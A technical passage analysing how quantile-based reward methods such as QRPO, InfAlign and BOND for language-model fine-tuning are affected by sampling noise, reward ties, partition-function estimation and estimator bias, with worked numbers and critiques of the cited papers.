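For a response with $q=0.9$ and $\beta=0.01$, the exact target is about 1/220 of the response's original probability. With $n=10$, the only estimate above the threshold is 10 out of 10, which occurs with probability $0.9^{10}=0.35$. In those 35 percent of cases, QRPO pushes the response's probability toward 100 times its original value when it should lower it.

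This error occurs 90 percent of the time with one sample, 73 percent with three, 12 percent with 20 and 2 percent with 100. The rate can also jump as $n$ grows, because the estimate can take only $n+1$ values. Going from $n=21$ to $n=22$ raises it from 11 to 34 percent, because a response that loses to one sample then gets 0.955, just above the threshold, instead of 0.952, just below it. But a response with $q=0.98$, which should rise, then falls by mistake 7 percent of the time instead of 35. At small β, it therefore helps to check where the possible values of $\hat q$ lie relative to the threshold before choosing $n$.

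An unbiased target can still push the policy in the wrong direction most of the time. For $n=1$ and $\beta=0.01$, the target is $1-0.954=0.046$ if the response beats the reference sample and $-0.954$ if it loses. A response with $q=0.9$ gets, on average, nine small pushes up for every large push down. The targets average $-0.054$, the same as the target from the true quantile. A run with few similar examples may not include enough of the large pushes to get close to this average.

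At $\beta=0.0003$, a loss to the single reference sample produces an initial error about 400 times as large as a win does, so the early updates come almost entirely from losing responses. Matrenok and colleagues observed that both preferred and rejected responses lost probability in offline training when $\beta$ was between 0.0001 and 0.01. They attribute the gain in reward to generalization, because lowering the probability of bad responses more than that of good ones shifts probability to even better responses that are not in the data. They also saw models improve quickly and then deteriorate sharply, and consider such small values unsuitable for training on many tasks at once. Success with $n=1$ at such small $\beta$ is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the quantiles accurately.

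### Training runs with different numbers of samples

Matrenok and colleagues call the number of reference samples "a new dimension for pre-computation scaling", meaning that more computation before training should produce a better model. They tested this with their Llama-based model on Magpie-Air, a chat dataset with 98,000 training prompts and responses from a stronger Llama model. They varied the number of reference samples for several values of β and measured the average ArmoRM reward of the trained model's responses to test prompts.

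The experiment used two kinds of training data. In the off-policy runs, the reference policy generated the training responses, and reward rose steadily as the number of reference samples increased. In the offline runs, the training responses came from the dataset, and one or three reference samples gave nearly the best result.

Whether offline or off-policy data worked better also depended on β. At $\beta=0.1$, off-policy training overtook offline training with relatively few reference samples and stayed ahead. At $\beta=0.003$, offline training reached the highest rewards in the experiment, and off-policy training needed many samples to come close. This agrees with the calculation above, in which a smaller β makes each error in the quantile more harmful.

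The paper describes its error bars as standard deviations over three seeds, but the team repeated only the evaluation sampling because repeating the training was too expensive. The bars therefore leave out the variation from drawing new reference samples, which is the noise the experiment studies. The team also used validation data to choose the learning rate and checkpoint separately for each number of samples $n$. A steady trend over several values of $n$ is reasonable evidence, unlike a small difference between two neighbouring values.

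For the final runs, Matrenok and colleagues used one reference sample per prompt on Magpie-Air, three on UltraFeedback and 20 on LeetCode. The LeetCode set has only 2,641 training problems, so errors can cancel over fewer prompts. With one reference sample, the Llama-based model reached a length-corrected win rate of 50.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that compares answers with those of a GPT-4 model. Three other training methods that need no quantiles reached between 46.3 and 49.2 percent.

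Using 100 samples is easier to justify in InfAlign-CTRL, because even with that many, an error of one standard error at $q=0.9$ changes the reward by about a third under the transform $e^{10u}$. With the logarithm used by Amini and colleagues, responses at low quantiles need the most samples. The standard error of $\log\hat q$ is approximately $\sqrt{(1-q)/(nq)}$. With 100 samples, this is 0.03 at $q=0.9$ but 0.3 at $q=0.1$, and the best-of-N objective multiplies it by $N-1$. A sample size that works for one transform may therefore be much too small for another.

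### Why offline responses seem to need fewer samples

Matrenok and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of data to where the training responses fall in the reference policy's reward distribution. The policy's own responses fall in the dense part, where additional samples make the quantile estimate more precise. They argue that additional samples do not necessarily improve precision for responses from a stronger model, which fall in the sparse right tail.

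The standard error formula does not support the second half of this claim. Going from one sample to 100 cuts the error by a factor of ten at every quantile, from 0.50 to 0.05 at $q=0.5$ and from 0.17 to 0.017 at $q=0.97$. More samples help in the tail too, but the absolute gain is smaller because the error there starts smaller.

Even this corrected explanation covers only part of the training data. For the reference policy's own responses, $q$ is uniform, so $q(1-q)$ averages $1/6$, or 0.167. In the offline preference dataset mentioned earlier, preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and rejected ones 0.45. For a group with mean $m$, the average of $q(1-q)$ is at most $m(1-m)$, which is 0.082 for the preferred responses and 0.248 for the rejected ones. QRPO trains on both, so their combined average could be as high as 0.165. If Magpie-Air is similar, its offline labels may be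 almost as noisy as its off-policy ones.

A more plausible reason is that the offline responses are easier to tell apart. The preferred responses beat a single reference sample twice as often as the rejected ones, so even one-sample labels separate the two groups clearly. Randomly drawn off-policy responses all come from one distribution. Their true quantiles have a variance of $1/12$. The variance of the label noise is twice that with $n=1$ and one tenth of it with $n=20$. The offline responses also come from a better model, so training on them may help the policy even when the labels are poor.

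The team's other results allow a partial check. They trained QRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, on the same prompts. The starting model generated six responses per prompt, and the two off-policy versions used either a random pair or the best and worst of the six. Using the best and worst reduces the average of $q(1-q)$ from 0.167 to 0.107 and spreads the true quantiles further apart, so quantile noise should harm training less. The table gives average ArmoRM rewards on test prompts, with QRPO first and DPO second, for runs without additional supervised fine-tuning.

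| Model and dataset | $n$ | Offline | Off-policy, random pair | Off-policy, best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 1 | 0.1879 / 0.1903 | 0.1804 / 0.1804 | 0.1788 / 0.1761 |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 1 | 0.1782 / 0.1783 | 0.1695 / 0.1810 | 0.1757 / 0.1820 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 3 | 0.1466 / 0.1452 | 0.1505 / 0.1485 | 0.1508 / 0.1491 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 3 | 0.1424 / 0.1381 | 0.1349 / 0.1458 | 0.1469 / 0.1484 |

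The Mistral results fit the noise explanation well. QRPO matched or beat DPO on offline data, fell clearly behind on random pairs, and recovered much of the loss with the best and worst responses. On UltraFeedback, no QRPO checkpoint trained on random pairs improved on the untrained Mistral model, which also scored 0.1349. The Llama results do not fit, because QRPO did as well as DPO on random pairs with the same small $n$. The offline comparison on UltraFeedback also gives QRPO an advantage, because DPO learned from GPT-4's preferences while ArmoRM scored the results. On this evidence, one to three samples can be too few for off-policy data at small β, but are not always. Retraining Mistral on the random pairs with 20 or 100 samples would show whether quantile noise was the cause.

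### Estimating the partition function instead

Instead of estimating quantiles, one could keep the raw reward and estimate the partition function $Z(x)$ from the same $n$ reference samples. Matrenok and colleagues compare the noise of the two approaches, assuming that the rewards for a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$.

Under this assumption $e^{R/\beta}$ has a lognormal distribution, and its variance divided by its squared mean is $e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2}-1$. Averaging $n$ samples divides this ratio by $n$. If $n$ is large enough for $\hat Z$ to stay close to $Z$, a straight-line approximation of the logarithm gives

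$$\operatorname{SD}(\beta\log\hat Z)\approx\frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2}-1}$$

For $\sigma=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this formula gives the requirement mentioned earlier of about $e^{100}$ samples. The paper gives this number as $10^{40}$, but it is closer to $10^{43}$.

The approximation is valid only when $n$ is far larger than $e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2}$, but the paper's plot of the two noise levels uses $n=10$. With ten samples, the error is mostly bias. The highest of the ten rewards dominates $\hat Z$, so $\beta\log\hat Z$ averages about 1.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.6, while the true value is $\sigma^2/(2\beta)=5$. The policy would raise the probability of every response with a reward above roughly 1.3, or about 9 percent of the reference policy's responses, instead of only the three in ten million that score above 5. An empirical quantile from ten samples has no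 bias, and its standard error is at most 0.16.

Matrenok and colleagues add that any reward distribution with an infinite right tail behaves at least as badly as the normal one. That is too broad, since a tail that falls off faster than the normal distribution's makes the estimate easier. Their numerical example uses a β of 0.1 both for raw rewards, which have a standard deviation of 1, and for quantiles, which have a standard deviation of 0.29 under the reference policy. A wider spread of rewards acts like a smaller β, so the penalty is much weaker for the raw rewards.

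Scaling the normal rewards down to a standard deviation of 0.29 makes the comparison fairer. Reducing the noise in $\beta\log\hat Z$ to 0.1 then takes about 4,200 samples per prompt, while estimating a quantile at the median to the same precision takes 25. At $\beta=0.01$, the quantile estimate still needs 25 samples, but the partition function estimate needs about $10^{360}$.

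## Ties and rewards with few possible values

QRPO's formula for $Z_q$ relies on uniform reference quantiles, which are uniform only if two responses almost never get exactly the same reward. Many reward functions do not meet this condition.

### Where ties come from

A pass/fail check has two possible rewards, and a five-point rating scale has five. A test pass rate has one more possible value than there are tests. Matrenok and colleagues ran between 20 and 100 tests per LeetCode problem, which allows 21 to 101 different rewards. Pass rates also tend to bunch at 0 and 1, since a program that crashes on startup passes no tests and a correct program passes them all.

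Computers round the scores of a neural reward model, so different responses can tie. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in neural networks, has only 128 values between 0.125 and 0.25, the range that contains every average ArmoRM reward in the earlier comparison with DPO. Training responses and stored samples need the same rounding, because otherwise scores that should tie may differ. Duplicate responses also tie. If a prompt asks for a yes or a no, 20 reference samples may contain only two or three different texts.

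The theory in InfAlign assumes that no two responses to a prompt have the same reward. The paper defends this continuous model as a reasonable approximation when each response is improbable. Low probabilities make duplicate responses rare, but they don't prevent ties under pass/fail rewards, because thousands of different programs, each very improbable, can all pass.

### Four ways to count a tie

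For a given response, let $p_<$ be the probability that a reference response scores strictly below it, and $p_\le$ the probability that one scores at or below it. The difference $p_\le-p_<$ is the probability of a tie. There are four common conventions for the quantile:

- **At or below:** $q=p_\le$, so a tie counts as a full win. QRPO uses this.
- **Strictly below:** $q=p_<$, so a tie counts as a loss. Amini and colleagues use this.
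- **Mid-rank:** $q=(p_<+p_\le)/2$, so a tie counts as half a win. InfAlign uses this.
- **Random tie-breaking:** $q=p_<+V(p_\le-p_<)$, where $V$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The rank histogram needs this to come out flat.

We can estimate any of them by replacing the two probabilities with shares of the $n$ reference samples. For random tie-breaking, we can give every response, including the stored ones, its own random number and let the higher number win a tie. Tossing a separate coin for each tied sample is not equivalent, because with many samples about half the coins land each way and the result is close to the mid-rank quantile.

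Suppose a prompt has a pass/fail reward, and 30 percent of the reference policy's responses pass.

| Convention | Quantile of a failing response | Quantile of a passing response | Average over reference responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or below | 0.7 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Strictly below | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Mid-rank | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Random tie-breaking | between 0 and 0.7 | between 0.7 and 1 | 0.5 |

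Two independent reference responses tie with probability $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$, and each wins outright with probability $0.42/2=0.21$. The reference policy's average quantile is therefore 0.21 if ties count as losses, 0.79 if they count as wins, and 0.5 if they count as half a win. Under the at-or-below convention, a trained model with an average quantile of 0.79 on this prompt may not have improved.

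The convention also changes what the model learns. The gap between a passing and a failing response equals the reference pass rate $p$ under "at or below", $1-p$ under "strictly below", and always 0.5 under mid-rank. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of passing by the exponential of this gap over $\beta$. For $\beta=0.1$, its pass rates are:

| Reference pass rate | At or below | Mid-rank | Strictly below |
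|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 60% | 99.5% |
| 30% | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 96% |

Under "at or below", the policy learns almost nothing from a prompt that the reference policy solves one time in a hundred, because failing responses already have a quantile of 0.99. Under "strictly below", such hard prompts have the largest gap between passing and failing responses. Mid-rank gives hard and easy prompts the same gap, which makes it the safest default for pass/fail rewards, but only without a transform. With InfAlign's exponential $e^{10u}$, a passing response gets a reward of about 21,000 on a prompt with a pass rate of 1 percent and about 245 on one with a pass rate of 90 percent.

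Without a transform, random tie-breaking has the same optimal policy as mid-rank but adds noise. The policy affects the text but not the random number $V$, so only the average over $V$ matters, and that average is the mid-rank quantile.

### The partition function for discrete rewards

With $\beta=0.1$, the continuous formula gives $Z_q=0.1\,(e^{10}-1)\approx 2{,}203$. In the example with a pass rate of 30 percent, QRPO gives passing responses a quantile of 1, so their total probability under the optimal policy should be

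$$0.3\cdot\frac{e^{1/0.1}}{2{,}203}=0.3\cdot\frac{22{,}026}{2{,}203}\approx 3$$

which is impossible. Failing responses would add another 0.35.

The error comes from averaging $e^{q/\beta}$ over a uniform variable when $q$ has only two values, 0.7 and 1. Matrenok and colleagues derive the correct average for discrete rewards. Suppose the reward takes $K$ values in ascending order, with reference probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$. A response with the $i$-th value has the quantile $F_i=p_1+\dots+p_i$, and grouping the responses by reward gives

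$$Z(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\,e^{F_i/\beta}$$

In the example, $Z=0.7\,e^{7}+0.3\,e^{10}\approx 768+6{,}608=7{,}376$. The passing responses have a total probability of $6{,}608/7{,}376\approx 0.90$ and the failing ones 0.10. Unlike $Z_q$, this constant depends on the prompt, and one has to estimate the probabilities $p_i$ by counting how often each value occurs among the stored rewards.

In QRPO's loss, the larger $Z$ raises the threshold $\beta\log Z$ from 0.77 to 0.89. With the continuous formula, the loss's target for every passing response is ten times its probability under the reference policy, although a factor of 3.3 would already bring the total probability of passing responses to 1. The target for failing responses is half their reference probability, when the correct factor is about 0.15. No policy can meet both targets. With unlimited training responses from the reference policy, the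 loss is smallest at a pass rate of about 72 percent instead of 90.

More generally, the continuous formula gives the responses tied at the highest reward a total probability of about $p_K/\beta$, so it fails whenever $p_K$, the share of reference responses tied at the top, exceeds $\beta$. Breaking ties at random doesn't fix the formula. In the example, the average targets then match the mid-rank quantiles, and the probabilities add up to only 0.68.

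Matrenok and colleagues recommend the discrete formula when the reward has fewer than ten possible values. Above that, they consider the continuous formula a decent approximation and prefer it because it needs no estimated probabilities. But the number of values required depends on $\beta$. If the reward has $K$ equally likely values, the correct $Z$ exceeds $Z_q$ by the factor

$$\frac{h}{1-e^{-h}},\qquad h=\frac{1}{K\beta}$$

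For ten values, this factor is 1.6 at $\beta=0.1$ and 10 at $\beta=0.01$. Reducing it to 1.6 at $\beta=0.01$ takes about 100 values, so a limit on $K\beta$ would be a better rule than a limit on $K$.

This affects the LeetCode experiment, in which Matrenok and colleagues treated the test pass rate as continuous and tried $\beta$ between 0.003 and 0.03. Even at 0.03, the continuous formula fails on any problem for which more than 3 percent of the reference programs pass every test. The starting model passed 20.9 percent of tests on average, so the formula probably failed on many problems. QRPO still did better than the other methods, with an average pass rate of 32.7 percent compared with 30.2 percent for DPO, so the mismatch evidently did not ruin training. It is unknown whether the discrete formula would have done better.

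The QRPO paper uses the fraction of tests passed as its LeetCode reward, instead of a plain pass or fail, for two reasons. LeetCode problems often leave edge cases unspecified while the tests still require a particular answer, so a program that passes 99 percent of the tests may be correct, yet a pass/fail reward would give it zero. QRPO's theory also assumes a reward that can be treated as continuous. The paper leaves pass/fail rewards to future work.

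They also left open how noise affects the discrete version, where both the quantile and $Z$ are estimates. We can work out part of the answer for pass/fail rewards. Let $\hat p$ be the share of reference samples that pass. For small $\beta$, the target log ratio of a passing response is close to $-\log\hat p$. With $n=10$ and $p=0.3$, its standard error is roughly 0.5 however small $\beta$ is. The target for a failing response is close to $-\hat p/\beta-\log\hat p$, and its error grows as $\beta$ shrinks. At $\beta=0.01$, this target is about −29 with a standard error of about 15, so it is very noisy but almost always has the right sign. Neither target is linear in $\hat p$, so the errors don't average out exactly, whereas they do with the continuous formula.

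### Best-of-N with ties

BOND's exact best-of-N formula uses both $p_\le$ and $p_<$:

$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\;p_\le^{\,N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{p_<}{p_\le}\right)^{i-1}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{p_\le^{\,N}-p_<^{\,N}}{p_\le-p_<}$$

The second form follows from summing the geometric series. Its numerator is the probability that the best of $N$ draws has the same reward as $y$, which happens when no draw scores above that reward and at least one equals it. Sessa and colleagues derive the formula for strictly ordered responses, with reward ties broken by any rule. The formula also holds for pass/fail rewards if best-of-N picks at random among the tied winners.

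The sum in the first form is the correction omitted from training. It lies between 1 and $N$. For continuous rewards it equals $N$ for every response, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. With pass/fail rewards it differs between passing and failing responses, so omitting it changes the target distribution substantially. For example, with $N=4$ and a reference pass rate of 30 percent, best-of-4 passes with probability $1-0.7^4=0.76$. The correction is 2.53 for passing responses and 1 for failing ones. Without it, a response sampled from the target distribution passes with probability only 0.56.

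### When all reference samples tie

With a pass/fail reward and pass probability $p$, all $n$ samples have the same reward with probability $p^n+(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.3$, this is 37 percent with three samples and under 0.1 percent with 20. For a hard prompt with $p=0.05$, it is still 36 percent with 20 samples and 0.6 percent with 100. With $n=1$, it is always 100 percent. When all the samples have the same reward and the response has it too, the response's empirical quantile depends entirely on the tie convention.

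| Reference samples | Response | At or below | Strictly below | Mid-rank | Random tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fail | Fails | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | random, 0.5 on average |
| All fail | Passes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All pass | Fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All pass | Passes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | random, 0.5 on average |

The most harmful entry is the first 1 in the at-or-below column. On the hardest prompts, where every reference sample fails, another failing response gets the highest possible quantile. QRPO with the continuous formula then has a target of $1-(1+\beta\log\beta)=-\beta\log\beta$, which is positive for $\beta$ below 1. This target pushes the failing response towards ten times its original probability at $\beta=0.1$, and towards 100 times at $\beta=0.01$.

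The discrete formula removes this error. When all samples tie, the estimated $Z$ is $e^{1/\beta}$ and the target for a quantile of 1 is zero, so the policy is not pushed to change. But if those samples all fail, a passing response from a dataset or a stronger model also gets a target of zero, although it is the most useful example for that prompt. Counting only the samples strictly below a response would give the failing responses a quantile of 0 and the passing one a quantile of 1. On easy prompts, however, when all samples pass, it would give passing and failing responses the same quantile of 0.

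Mid-rank separates passing from failing responses in both cases. It also suits PPO, because if every response to a prompt earns 0.5, none does better than expected once PPO has learned to predict that reward. One could also drop prompts whose stored rewards are all equal. This loses little when the training responses come from the reference policy and tie as well, but it discards the rare solutions to hard prompts when the responses come from elsewhere. Drawing more reference samples before dropping a prompt is worthwhile, although it can't help if the reference policy never succeeds.

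### Merging close scores on purpose

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) argues that reward models should produce more ties because they are oversensitive, meaning that they give different scores to equally good responses. For example, the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" has several correct answers. The reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, −1.3 and Robert Farah, a men's doubles champion, −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8. A policy can learn whatever causes such differences, such as a preference for famous names or a certain style.

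They measure discriminative ability, the probability that a better response scores higher than a worse one, and specificity, the probability that two equally good responses get the same score, up to a small tolerance. In their mathematical model, the score is a linear function of the response's true quality, which comes in whole steps, plus a smaller error that depends on the text. If the error is always less than half a step, a worse response never scores higher than a better one, but two equally good responses almost never get exactly the same score. Rounding the scores at thresholds halfway between the steps gives equally good responses the same score without reducing discriminative ability. This requires knowing the thresholds, which nobody does for a real reward model.

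Their practical method, reward clustering, estimates which scores are too close to separate:

1. Run the reward model four times on each response in a batch, switching off a random 2 percent of the network's units each time (dropout). The spread of the four scores measures their uncertainty.
2. For each pair of responses, calculate the probability that their true scores differ by less than a chosen amount $\Delta$, assuming normally distributed errors.
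3. Group the responses so that this probability exceeds a chosen minimum for every pair in a group.
4. Number the groups from worst to best and use the number as the reward.

Viswanathan and colleagues chose $\Delta$ and the minimum probability using only 13 handwritten prompts. They then tested the method on the subset of prompts with several correct answers in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The table gives percentages before and after clustering. The last column is the share of prompts for which every correct answer outscored every wrong one.

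| Reward model | Specificity | Discriminative ability | All correct answers on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 99.0 → 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 88.2 → 67.7 |
| GRM | 41.4 → 78.5 | 97.0 → 82.6 | 83.3 → 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 35.4 → 56.0 | 93.3 → 85.4 | 68.6 → 36.3 |

The average of specificity and discriminative ability rose for all four models. Viswanathan and colleagues call the loss of discriminative ability modest. That is fair for the Skywork models but not for GRM, which lost 14 points. Scores in the last column fell sharply for every model because merging even one correct answer with a wrong one fails the prompt.

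The training experiments are more relevant to reward quantiles. In one, Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models on preference data in which 10 or 20 percent of the pairs favored hedging words such as "possibly" instead of correctness. Policies trained on the raw scores first got better at the task and then worse. When 20 percent of the pairs favored hedging, the policies' answers became full of hedges. Clustering limited the hedging and preserved most of the task performance.

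In another experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the four public reward models, using GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response with the average of a group sampled for the same prompt. Clustering improved 10 of 24 comparisons by more than one standard deviation, and they report no significant losses. That criterion is lenient with only three runs per setting. With Skywork V2 and the stronger KL penalty, the average score on the MATH benchmark was 51.6 without clustering and 33.4 with it, but this didn't count as a loss because one collapsed run had raised the standard deviation to 28.3. With ArmoRM, clustering raised the average MATH score from about 20 to 38 or 45, depending on the penalty. The model had scored 47.2 before training, so clustering prevented much of the damage from training but didn't improve on the original model.

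Quantiles can make oversensitivity worse. Suppose the top 30 percent of the reference policy's responses are equally good and their scores differ only by tiny errors. Their quantiles still run from 0.7 to 1, and at $\beta=0.1$ the optimal policy favours the highest-scoring of them over the lowest by a factor of $e^3$, about 20. Drawing more reference samples only makes this meaningless ranking more precise. Merging these scores into a single value before counting would remove the ranking, and the mid-rank convention would then give all of these responses a quantile of 0.85.

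Merging also reduces sampling noise under mid-rank. If $t$ is the probability of a tie, the variance of the estimate falls from $q(1-q)/n$ to $\big(q(1-q)-t/4\big)/n$. For $q=0.85$ and $t=0.3$, this cuts the variance by more than half. But merging leaves the reward with fewer values, so QRPO would need the discrete partition function, with the correct quantiles for its tie convention.

Reward clustering doesn't work directly in a quantile estimate, because group numbers are meaningful only within one batch. A response in group 3 of one batch can't be compared with a stored sample in group 3 of another, so one would have to cluster each response with its reference samples. In InfAlign-CTRL, every new response could then change the groups. Calculating fixed thresholds once per prompt from the reference samples would avoid this.

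The choice of $\Delta$ would also need care. Viswanathan and colleagues set it to 0.08 for ArmoRM, but the best QRPO model on Magpie-Air raised the average ArmoRM reward by only about 0.045 over its starting model. With a $\Delta$ that large, many real improvements could count as ties with the reference samples.

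## Where the quantile estimate is biased

The empirical quantile is unbiased for any $n$ if the response is independent of the reference samples. Independence fails when the response is one of those samples, or when someone keeps a response because its estimate was high. Applying a nonlinear transform such as the logarithm to the estimate adds bias even when independence holds. Training on more prompts averages out noise but does not remove bias.

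### Ranking a response against itself

Generating text takes a lot of compute, so people may want to use the reference samples as training responses too. Matrenok and colleagues point out that QRPO allows this, and that someone who trains in several rounds can add each round's reference samples to the training set.

The problem is that a response always scores at or below itself. One of its $n$ comparisons is therefore a certain win, and only the other $n-1$ carry information:

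$$\mathbb{E}[\hat q]=\frac{1+(n-1)q}{n}=q+\frac{1-q}{n}$$

For a median response, the quantile estimate averages 0.525 with 20 samples, 0.67 with three and 1 with one, instead of 0.5. The bias is largest for the worst responses, whose estimates are too high by almost $1/n$ on average with $n$ samples, and it falls to zero for the best responses.

The remedy is to leave the response out of its own comparison. If $c$ is the number of samples at or below the response, including itself, the leave-one-out estimate is

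$$\hat q_{\text{loo}}=\frac{c-1}{n-1}$$

The leave-one-out estimate is unbiased because the remaining $n-1$ samples are independent of the response. In the example with ten rewards, the sample with a reward of 1.8 is seventh from the bottom, so its plain estimate is 0.7 and its leave-one-out estimate is $6/9=0.67$. The lowest sample's estimate drops from 0.1 to 0. Under the mid-rank convention, the response ties with itself, so one subtracts 0.5 from the count instead of 1. The code should exclude the response by its position in the list, because deleting every reward equal to its own would also remove the rewards of other samples that tie with it. Such ties are common with test pass rates.

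RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm in the open-source TRL library, also uses a leave-one-out estimate. It compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, as Mintlify's *RLOO trainer* describes. If that average included the response's own reward, every difference would shrink by the same factor, $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$, which acts like a slightly different learning rate. Including the response itself matters more in QRPO, because it also shifts the quantiles upwards and QRPO compares them with a fixed threshold. With five samples and $\beta=0.1$, the threshold is 0.77, and the second-best sample is above it by the plain count (0.8) but below it by the leave-one-out estimate (0.75). With 20 samples, the top five responses are above the threshold under both estimates.

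QRPO's algorithm box and the loss function printed in the paper both average over every stored reward, without excluding the response being ranked. The training script could exclude it earlier, when assembling the stored rewards for each response, but the paper doesn't describe such a step. For LeetCode, Matrenok and colleagues generated 20 training responses per problem and used 20 reference samples, but they don't say whether these were the same 20. If they were, the bias was at most 0.05, which is less than half the standard error at the median.

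The overlap would matter more in their experiment on the number of reference samples, where more samples helped off-policy training but barely changed offline training. Self-counting would produce this pattern, because its bias shrinks as $1/n$ and can't affect responses from another model. Less noisy estimates also explain it without any overlap, so anyone repeating the experiment should draw the two sets separately.

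### Curved transforms and powers of the quantile

Suppose the training reward is $f(q)$, and we replace $q$ with $\hat q$. Expanding $f$ around the true quantile gives

$$f(\hat q)\approx f(q)+f'(q)(\hat q-q)+\tfrac12 f''(q)(\hat q-q)^2$$

On average, the middle term vanishes and the squared error equals the variance of $\hat q$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\hat q)]\approx f(q)+\frac{f''(q)}{2}\cdot\frac{q(1-q)}{n}$$

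The identity transform has no curvature and therefore no bias. On average, estimates are too high under a transform that curves upwards, such as an exponential, and too low under the logarithm, which curves downwards.

Powers are the simplest case, and they matter because a response's best-of-$N$ probability contains $q^{N-1}$. With BOND's settings of $N=8$ and 16 reference samples, the expansion predicts that $\hat q^{\,7}$ overstates $q^7$ by 15 percent on average at $q=0.9$. The exact figure, from summing over the binomial distribution of the count, is 14 percent.

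For powers, the bias can be removed completely. $q^k$ is the probability that $k$ independent reference samples all score at or below the response. Among the stored samples, the share of groups of $k$ that meet this condition is

$$\widehat{q^k}=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

where $c$ is again the number at or below, now for a response that is not in the list. Every group of $k$ different samples is a fair trial, so the estimate is unbiased whenever $n\ge k$. If a response beats 14 of 16 samples, the plain estimate of $q^7$ is 0.39 and the unbiased one is 0.30.

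Most other transforms have no unbiased estimate. The expected value of any function of the count is a polynomial in $q$ of degree at most $n$, because the binomial probabilities are such polynomials. The logarithm and the exponential are not polynomials, so neither has an unbiased estimate. Both are infinite sums of powers, though, and the first $n$ of those powers can be estimated from the samples without bias.

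### The logarithm

For $f(q)=\log q$, the second derivative is $-1/q^2$, so the bias is about

$$-\frac{1-q}{2nq}$$

This bias is tiny for good responses. At $q=0.9$ with ten samples, the formula gives −0.0056 and the exact value is −0.0060. The bias grows quickly as $q$ approaches zero, and the formula stops working there. At $q=0.1$ with ten samples, there is a 35 percent chance ($0.9^{10}$) that no sample scores at or below the response, which makes the estimate zero and its logarithm minus infinity. Strictly speaking, the average logarithm is minus infinity for any $n$, since a count of zero is always possible.

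Discarding responses with a count of zero reverses the bias, because it removes the cases where the estimate would have been lowest. At $q=0.1$ with ten samples, the remaining estimates of $\log q$ average −1.97, while the true value is −2.30.

A better approach is to add small constants to the count. Add-one smoothing uses $(c+1)/(n+2)$, as if there had been one extra win and one extra loss. With general constants $a$ and $b$, a similar expansion gives

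$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{c+a}{n+b}\right]-\log q\;\approx\;\frac{a-\frac12}{nq}+\frac{\frac12-b}{n}$$

Both terms vanish for every $q$ when $a=b=\frac12$, so adding one half to both the count and $n$ is the better choice when taking a logarithm.

The power series $-\log q=\sum_{k\ge1}(1-q)^k/k$ gives another estimator. We can estimate each power of $1-q$ from the samples that score above the response. Summing the first $n$ terms and flipping the sign gives $H_c-H_n$ as the estimate of $\log q$, where $H_c=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1c$ is a harmonic number and $H_0=0$. The estimate's bias comes only from the omitted terms. The table compares the average errors for ten samples.

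| Estimate of $\log q$ | $q=0.1$ | $q=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, discarding zero counts | +0.33 | −0.006 |
| Add-one: $\log\frac{c+1}{n+2}$ | +0.40 | −0.08 |
| Add-half: $\log\frac{c+1/2}{n+1/2}$ | +0.14 | less than 0.001 |
| Harmonic: $H_c-H_n$ | +0.18 | less than 0.001 |

Add-one smoothing does worst in both columns. It pulls the quantile estimates for good responses towards the middle, although they need hardly any correction. The best-of-$N$ objective multiplies the error by $N-1$, so for $N=8$ an error of −0.08 becomes −0.57.

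Variational best-of-$N$ and BOND both take the logarithm of the plain count. At the start of BOND's training, the policy equals the reference policy, so the count is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16. About 6 percent of responses would therefore have a count of 0 and, without a floor, a reward of minus infinity.

J-BOND avoids this bias by penalizing a response that scores below both of two samples. The average penalty is quadratic in $q$, so two samples estimate it without bias, and its difference from the logarithm is known in advance.

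QRPO can also use the logarithm of the quantile, with the partition function $\beta/(1+\beta)$. In preliminary experiments, Matrenok and colleagues found that it performed slightly worse than the plain quantile. Their analysis shows that for small enough $\beta$, a wide class of increasing transforms leads to nearly the same optimal policy, so they attribute the difference to how the optimization proceeds. Estimation error could also explain it, because with a single reference sample the estimated logarithm is either zero or minus infinity, and whatever floor replaces the infinity determines most of the training signal. They don't report the sample size for these experiments, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

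### The exponential

For InfAlign-CTRL's transform $e^{10u}$, the second derivative is 100 times the function itself. The relative bias is therefore about $50\,q(1-q)/n$, which at $q=0.9$ comes to 4.5 percent with 100 samples and 45 percent with ten. The binomial distribution also gives an exact result:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{10\hat q}\big]=\big(1-q+q\,e^{10/n}\big)^n$$

At $q=0.9$, this exceeds $e^{9}$ by 4.5 percent with 100 samples and by 41 percent with ten. The transform for worst-of-4, $-e^{-10u}$, overstates the penalty for a response at $q=0.1$ by the same percentages.

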